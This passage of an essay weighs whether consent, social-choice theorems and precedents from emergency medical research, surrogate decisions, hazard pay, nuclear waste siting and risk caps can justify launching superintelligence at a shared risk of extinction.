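The drawback appears when nobody faces any risk. If the planner has one dose of medicine that is certain to give its recipient 4 units, she must give it to Cleo, only because Cleo dislikes gambling. If the dose gives 20 units, she must give it to Ben, since 20 units count as 20 for him and about 10.7 for Cleo. A defender can reply that this is impartial, because anyone with Cleo's attitude would get the same treatment, and Ben and Cleo each have priority in some cases. That answers the charge of favouritism, but it does not explain why Cleo's dislike of gambling should matter when the planner hands out medicine. Dietrich (2026), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, says of a related principle that rewarding risk aversion seems ethically unjustified.

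Another repair lets the history of a result affect its value. The extreme version, which Cibinel calls the Unanimity Rule, ranks results by whether everyone preferred the act that produced them. It ignores welfare, so if everyone preferred a launch that then killed them all, the rule would rank their extinction above the safe world they had turned down. Cibinel rejects it, but he proves that anyone who keeps unanimity and dominance must accept some version of one of two claims. Either attitudes to risk affect whose welfare comes first in choices without risk, or two results can differ in value even when each person is equally well off in both.

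Cibinel's own earlier proposal takes history into account more moderately, by asking what complaints people could make. The table shows why complaints might matter. If the planner chooses X and the coin lands heads, Cleo gets 4 instead of the 10 she would have had under Y, but the planner can answer that Cleo herself preferred the sure 4. On tails, Ben gets nothing, but he wanted the gamble. If the planner chooses Y, Ben does worse than under X on heads and Cleo does worse on tails, and the planner has no such answer for either of them. I would add that no one in the table is better off with Y on both heads and tails. This makes X much easier to defend than it first looked, though Cibinel concedes that his proposal is not yet a full theory of social choice.

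Dietrich gives up unanimity. He assumes that a person's attitude to gambles with her own welfare is constant, meaning that if every possible result improves by one unit, the gamble is worth one unit more to her. This lets him split her utility function into her welfare and a single number for her attitude, ρ, which is zero for a risk-neutral person and negative for a cautious one. He argues that Harsanyi implicitly made society risk-neutral about total welfare and so overrode its members' attitudes to risk. Dietrich's own rule, risk-impartial utilitarianism, adds up everyone's welfare and applies the average of their attitudes to gambles with the total.

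The idea resembles Scharding's ceiling, and it is fairer than imposing neutrality on cautious people. But it still overrides Ben and Cleo's agreement. Y's total is 14.5 or 4.5 and X's is 14 or 4, so society chooses Y whatever its attitude to risk. Dietrich acknowledges this kind of trade-off and finds it hard to choose, among theories that add up welfare, between those that keep unanimity and those that keep society's choices consistent.

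### Agreeing for conflicting reasons

All these theorems assume that people share the same probabilities. When their probabilities differ, unanimity becomes suspect. Metschl, in *Agents in Discord*, recounts an example by Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler in which two gentlemen agree to fight a duel because each is 90% sure that he will win. At least one of them is badly wrong, so their agreement gives society little reason to want the duel. The economist Philippe Mongin called such cases spurious unanimity.

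An agreement about AI could easily be spurious. Suppose success adds 20 years, so Ben's cut-off is 25% and Ada's is 77%. Ben thinks the risk is 10% and Ada thinks it is 50%, so both want a launch. But if Ada is right about the risk, Ben should oppose it. Isaac Levi proposed respecting an agreement only if it is robust, meaning each person would keep her preference after adopting anyone else's probabilities. This agreement fails the test because Ben, unlike Ada, would change his preference. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler would apply the unanimity principle only to options whose probabilities everyone agrees on.

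A defender of hypothetical consent can say that informed people would agree about the odds. Harsanyi similarly held that rational people with the same information come to the same beliefs. But Metschl points out that the information needed is often unavailable when a decision is due. A theorist who imagines informed people deciding about superintelligence has to choose the odds they would settle on, and that choice may determine whether Ben consents.

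### What the theorems mean for a launch

If the only choice is between launching AI and never launching it, and failure kills everyone, Blessenohl's dilemma cannot arise. The dilemma requires an option that everyone rejects even though it turns out better in every state. A launch that everyone rejects does not qualify, because everyone dies if it fails. Never launching does not qualify either when everyone wants a launch, because people who would die in a failure want the launch only if success would leave them better off. In the crude calculation with 100 years for everyone, Ada, Ben and Cleo all accept a 4% risk, and none of these theorems gives a reason to distrust that agreement. This gives the argument from consent some limited support.

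At most levels of risk, though, people do not agree, so the unanimity principle does not apply. Harsanyi's formula still gives an answer, but it depends on weights that his theorem does not supply. Suppose success adds 20 years to Ben's and Cleo's 60, and the risk is 10%. Ben gains 12 years on average. Cleo loses, but how much she loses on Ben's scale depends on how we match their utilities. If 60 years of life count the same for both, her loss is about 4.4 and society launches. If one more year at 60 counts the same for both, her loss is about 44 and society refuses. *Fair Utilitarianism* proposes a scale on which a transfer from a rich person to a poor one always raises welfare, but choosing that scale is a judgment about fairness that Ben and Cleo's agreement does not determine.

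Dietrich's rule has a different problem with shared risks, because it applies the average attitude to total welfare. People with Ben's stakes and the same mild caution, a ρ of −0.01 per year of life, would each accept a risk of up to 18%. Under the rule, a society of ten such people would accept at most 0.2%, and a society of a hundred would refuse even a risk of one in a trillion. This happens because the total at stake grows with the population while the tolerance for losing it stays fixed. Using average welfare instead would bring the cut-off back to 18%.

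Blessenohl's dilemma returns when the choice is between two ways of building superintelligence. Suppose both carry the same risk of killing everyone, and the table of X and Y describes the benefits if they succeed. Ben and Cleo both still prefer X after we add a state in which everybody dies under both plans, and Y still gives a better set of results in every state with survivors. So the theorems matter for decisions about who shares in the benefits and who bears the uncertainty about them, such as which diseases to work on first. They also matter for catastrophes that some people survive.

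They also affect the choice between launching now and waiting, because waiting replaces a risk that everyone shares with separate risks of dying. A planner who cares about equality in how people end up will treat the two differently. In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey recommends a family of criteria that find, for each possible result, the level of welfare that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then average these levels over the possible results. If a million people each run a separate 10% risk of death, about 100,000 will die, so the result is very unequal. One simple version of the criterion, using square roots, values it at 81% of the result in which everyone lives. If everyone shares a single 15% risk, they all live or all die, so there is no inequality, and the value is 85%. This planner would choose the 15% chance that everyone dies, although each of the million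 people would rather have the separate 10%.

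## Institutional practice: deciding for people who cannot be asked

Unlike the planners in these theorems, hospitals, employers and governments rarely know everyone's attitude to risk. They still routinely expose people to danger, and they have found ways of dealing with those who would object. Medical research on unconscious patients comes closest to hypothetical consent, because the researchers act before the patient can agree or refuse.

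### Emergency research without consent

Someone whose heart has stopped cannot agree to join a trial, but researchers can only learn how to treat her condition by studying people like her. Since 1996, US regulations have let them enrol such patients without consent. *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* (eCFR) lists the conditions. The patient's life must be in danger, and existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory. There must be too little time to ask whoever can legally consent for her, and no reasonable way to identify likely patients in advance. Taking part must offer her a prospect of direct benefit, at a risk that is reasonable for someone in her condition. An ethics board must approve the trial, and an independent committee must monitor it. If time allows, researchers must look for a relative who can object. As soon as they can, they must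 tell the patient that she may withdraw.

Researchers must also consult the local community and the kinds of people likely to become patients. The FDA, the US drug regulator, stresses in its guidance that this is not consent, since a community cannot agree on behalf of its members. The ethics board uses the consultation to find out who objects. If a religious sect opposes the trial, for example, the board can exclude its members, provided researchers can recognise them. Researchers may also offer a bracelet or wallet card to people who want to opt out, but the FDA does not require it.

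The rule is thus an exception to consent and does not treat the patient as having consented. But researchers do ask healthy people what they would want. *Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials* (Feldman, Hey and colleagues, 2019) gathered surveys that the organisers of 27 trials had sent to the FDA, covering 42,448 people.

| Question | Approved | Rejected | Neutral or no answer |
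|---|---|---|---|
| Could the trial take place in your community? | 86.5% | 7.7% | 5.9% |
| Could researchers enrol you? | 73.0% | 15.7% | 11.4% |
| Could researchers enrol a member of your family? | 68.6% | 21.4% | 10.0% |
| Is research without consent acceptable in principle? | 58.4% | 24.8% | 16.8% |

About one person in six would refuse to take part. The figure was 21% when researchers dialled random telephone numbers and 12% when they surveyed whoever was easy to reach. Refusal among actual patients may be higher still, because groups with more men or more African Americans tended to approve less, and the surveys underrepresented both. Men made up 43% of the people surveyed but 66% of those enrolled, and African Americans made up 17% of the people surveyed in the United States but 29% of those enrolled there.

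Few people opt out beforehand, but that shows little about what they want. The review *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* describes an experiment in which researchers sought mothers' consent to link their children's health records. When mothers had to opt in, 21% consented, whereas 95.6% counted as consenting when they had to opt out.

People may also never hear that they can refuse. Campwala, Guyette and colleagues (2020), in *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey*, interviewed injured patients and their relatives after a trial that gave some patients blood plasma during air transport to hospital. None had heard of the trial or its opt-out bracelet before the injury, and 8.6% said they would have opted out.

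Even so, 88% accepted that doctors had enrolled them or their relative without consent. Approval rose to 95% when interviewers said the plasma had saved lives, and fell to 80% when they asked people to imagine it had not helped. People thus judge a risk partly by how it turned out, as after-the-fact contractualists do. A survey after a superintelligence launch would have an extreme form of this bias, because nobody would be left to answer if the launch had failed.

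Agreement seems to be wider when the trial adds little danger. Lewis, Israel and colleagues (2026), in *Community consultation and public disclosure*, describe a trial of two sedatives that doctors already give routinely before inserting a breathing tube. Of 789 people surveyed, 92% agreed with or were indifferent to enrolling patients without consent. Willingness also depended on the circumstances in a South African survey reported in *The acceptability of delayed consent for prehospital emergency care research*. About 27% of respondents were unwilling to be in a study without consent if the only justification was that they could not speak for themselves, but only 13% were unwilling if their life was in danger and the research would help find a better treatment.

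An opt-out bracelet works because a paramedic can treat its wearer differently from the next patient, but nobody can opt out of a shared risk. Researchers can still survey a sample of people about such a risk, though the results do not settle what to do about those who say no. An ethics board can approve a trial that one person in six would refuse partly because other safeguards remain, such as a relative's right to object and the participant's right to withdraw. The FDA has never said how much approval is enough, so emergency research offers no precedent for the share of the world's population that would have to accept a launch.

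### Predicting what a patient would want

Outside medical research, doctors usually turn to the family of an unconscious patient. In most US states, the relative is supposed to choose as the patient would have chosen. Defenders of hypothetical consent take on the same task, but relatives have the advantage of knowing the person.

Relatives are still often wrong about what patients would want. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, combined 16 studies in which relatives tried to predict patients' choices in imagined emergencies. Across 2,595 pairs, the relatives were right about 68% of the time. Those the patient had picked did no better than those the law would appoint. In a set of studies about dementia and similar conditions, collected in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, agreement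 ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. It is unclear whether discussing the patient's wishes beforehand helps. Shalowitz and colleagues found no improvement, but one of the dementia studies found a substantial one.

These percentages overstate how well relatives spot unusual wishes, because guessing the popular answer is right for most patients. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients and their relatives considered treatments for a stroke. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and nothing, relatives correctly predicted the patient's choice 96% of the time, because nearly everyone wanted the drug. Only five patients would have refused it, and relatives identified one of them. When the choice was between the drug and joining a standard trial, 43 patients preferred the trial and relatives identified nine.

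*A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* suggests that some wrong predictions may come from differences in risk preferences between partners, even when the one deciding tries to follow the other's wishes. If that happens between spouses, it is likely to happen when the head of an AI company imagines what strangers would accept.

Shalowitz and colleagues then tried predicting without any knowledge of the individual. They assumed that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise does not. This rule was right in 78.5% of cases, while relatives in the same scenarios were right in 78.4%. The result supports using a representative person to predict patients' choices, but the rule gives everybody the majority's answer. In one of the surveys behind it,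 75% of adults said they would not want doctors to keep them alive in a hopeless coma, and the rule is wrong for any patient who would.

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed using traits like age, sex, education and religion to refine predictions of what patients would want. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) go further, proposing to train a language model on material from or about the individual patient. Other researchers built a prototype with somewhat different methods, and it was right up to 70.6% of the time, about as often as relatives usually are.

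Some critics think that even an accurate prediction could fail to respect the patient. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* objects to relying on population-wide correlations when a decision should reflect the patient's own values. Cleo might similarly say that being 20 is not her reason for refusing a gamble. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* replies that respecting someone's autonomy can mean choosing what she would have chosen, however one works it out. The critics' point is stronger where demographic traits predict preferences badly, as they do for attitudes to risk.

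*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for a patient. Twenty-one liked the idea of a predictor, but relatives wanted to make the final decision themselves, and some feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care. An AI company that commissioned a predictor of the public's consent would have an even clearer interest in the result than a hospital does.

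Better prediction would solve the hospital's problem, because each patient could then get the treatment she would have chosen. Even perfect prediction would not settle whether to take a shared risk that Ben and Cleo disagree about.

### Risks that people can choose or sell

Employers handle differences in risk attitude by paying more for dangerous work. Roofers and loggers earn somewhat more than they would in safe jobs requiring similar skill, and people who dislike the danger work elsewhere. Economists use the difference in pay to value a life. If workers accept an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year for an extra $1,000, the implied value of a life is $10 million. Regulators rely heavily on such estimates, and Charles Jones's model uses a figure of that size.

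The extra pay for dangerous work is measured among people who took the job. A more cautious person would want more than $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, and she may not appear in the data because she chose safer work. Poverty also pushes people into dangerous work they would otherwise refuse. The estimate therefore probably understates what it would take to persuade the whole population. It is also based on tiny risks, and someone who accepts $1,000 for that risk need not accept $1 million for a 1 in 10 chance of death.

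In infection trials, researchers deliberately infect paid volunteers but limit the danger to them. In 2021 British researchers gave 36 volunteers the virus that causes Covid-19. They paid them about £4,500 each and accepted only healthy people aged 18 to 29, whose risk of dying was very small. The volunteers gave actual consent to a risk they could not reverse once infected. The researchers also quarantined them to protect everyone who had not volunteered. If the virus had been likely to escape, the volunteers' consent would not have been enough. Ben's willingness to take a 10% risk of extinction is not enough either, because nobody can confine that risk to him.

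A nuclear waste site is a closer analogy to AI, because people who voted against it also live beside it. Governments let whole communities accept or refuse such a site. Finnish law gives the local council a veto, and in 2000 the council of Eurajoki voted 20 to 7 to accept a permanent repository. The seven members who voted against it did not consent, though residents who strongly object can move away.

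The system breaks down when no community is willing. In 2002 Congress overrode Nevada's veto of a repository at Yucca Mountain, but political opposition later stopped the project, and most of the waste has remained at the power stations that produced it. Nevada's refusal protected its residents but left the hazard with people elsewhere. A country that refuses to build superintelligence cannot even protect its own residents if another country builds it.

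Payment does not always increase agreement either. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked people in central Switzerland whether they would accept a waste repository in their community, and just over half said yes. When the economists added that the government would pay every resident thousands of dollars a year, only about a quarter did. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argued that the money had displaced a sense of civic duty. If so, promising people a share of the profits from AI could make some of them less willing to bear the risk.

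People who live near a nuclear reactor cannot individually refuse the risk of an accident or charge for bearing it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore decided in 1986 that their risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of dying in other accidents, or about 5 in 10 million a year. Differences in risk attitude hardly matter under a limit this low, because even very cautious people take much larger risks commuting to work.

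Of the methods discussed here, only a cap can protect everyone from a shared and irreversible risk without anyone knowing who they are or what they want. But a 1% chance of catastrophe in a year would be 20,000 times the Commission's ceiling, so applying that ceiling to superintelligence would amount to a ban for now. Ada could fairly reply that a limit set for power stations, which other kinds of power station can replace, is a poor guide to a machine that might save her life.

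### Is AI like surgery?

Bostrom compared launching superintelligence to surgery. Surgery is the easiest of these cases to justify, because the patient makes the decision and is the only one who may die. A closer comparison would be a hospital that operated on a whole town at once, with the same result for everyone, after asking some of the residents.

The US rule for emergency research is designed for people who cannot say no, so it is a fairer test than ordinary surgery. Ada might meet the condition that her life is in danger and existing treatments are unsatisfactory, but Ben is healthy and does not. Neither meets the condition about consent, because both are awake and able to answer. A company could reply that asking eight billion people is impractical, but under the rule researchers may skip consent only when patients are incapacitated, time is too short and nobody can tell in advance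 who the patients will be. With AI, everyone alive would be a subject, and developers have years to ask.

A company would also struggle to show that each person stood to benefit, since some people might not get the new medicine or might not want it, and it could not let anybody withdraw. A defender can rightly say that a rule for drug trials was never meant for decisions about civilisation, but then they can't use the medical analogy to justify the launch.

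### A bargain between old and young

The South African survey suggests that people who refuse a risk on one set of terms may accept it on another. Ada and Ben disagree mostly about timing, so a trade might bring them closer. The young would get a slower, safer launch, and society would spend heavily on medicine to keep the old alive until then. Bostrom found that lower death rates lengthen the best pause, but he did not propose such a trade between generations.

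In the earlier example, a launch now carries a 20% risk and a launch in ten years 5%. Waiting cuts Ada's chance of reaching the long life from 80% to about 15%. If new medicine halved her yearly risk of dying, her chance with a delayed launch would rise to about 40%, still only half her chance with an immediate one. She would break even only if her risk of dying fell to about a tenth of its present level. With the new medicine, waiting looks much better for people in their late sixties, because halving everyone's death rate would raise the age at which an American does better with an immediate launch from the mid-sixties to the early seventies.

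The trade is easier if success brings a smaller gain. Suppose it adds only 20 years to a person's life, and Ada's yearly risk of dying stays constant.

| | Launch now | Launch in ten years | Launch in ten years, with Ada's death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's expected years | 20.8 | 9.5 | 20.0 |

Halving Ada's death rate now makes up for nearly all of her loss. Ben gains about 12 years from the delay, so he could pay a good deal towards the research and still come out ahead, and he would also benefit from it in old age. The bargain therefore works best when the expected gain from superintelligence is smallest. If success would bring 1,400 years, almost no ordinary medical progress would compensate Ada for missing it.

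These figures are calculated from assumed risks, and we can only guess whether anyone could deliver the medicine. Death rates at 85 have taken decades to halve even in the healthiest countries. AI systems well short of superintelligence might speed up the research, but those most useful to biologists might also be more dangerous to build.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that delay gives researchers more time to make AI safe but also prolongs exposure to other threats, such as engineered pathogens, which a successful superintelligence might remove. He concludes that delay tends to reduce total risk only if the risk from AI is high compared with the others. In the ten-year example, the chance of another catastrophe killing everyone during the decade would have to be about 15% to cancel Ben's advantage from waiting. Most estimates are much lower, but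 each percentage point of that risk reduces his gain.

A trade over timing would do less for Cleo. If success adds only 20 years, her cut-off is about 3%, so she would refuse the launch whether it happened today or in ten years. She needs a lower risk, and so does anyone who expects nothing from success. Better medicine could make such people more reluctant, because it would improve the life they could lose.

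The old would also have to trust the young. Ada would give up the early launch immediately, but the medicine might arrive late or fail, and she might die first. One safeguard would be to start the research first and lengthen the pause only as death rates fell. That would protect Ada at Ben's expense, because if the medicine arrived late or failed, the launch would come sooner and at a higher risk. Nobody seems to have asked old and young people which of these terms they would accept.
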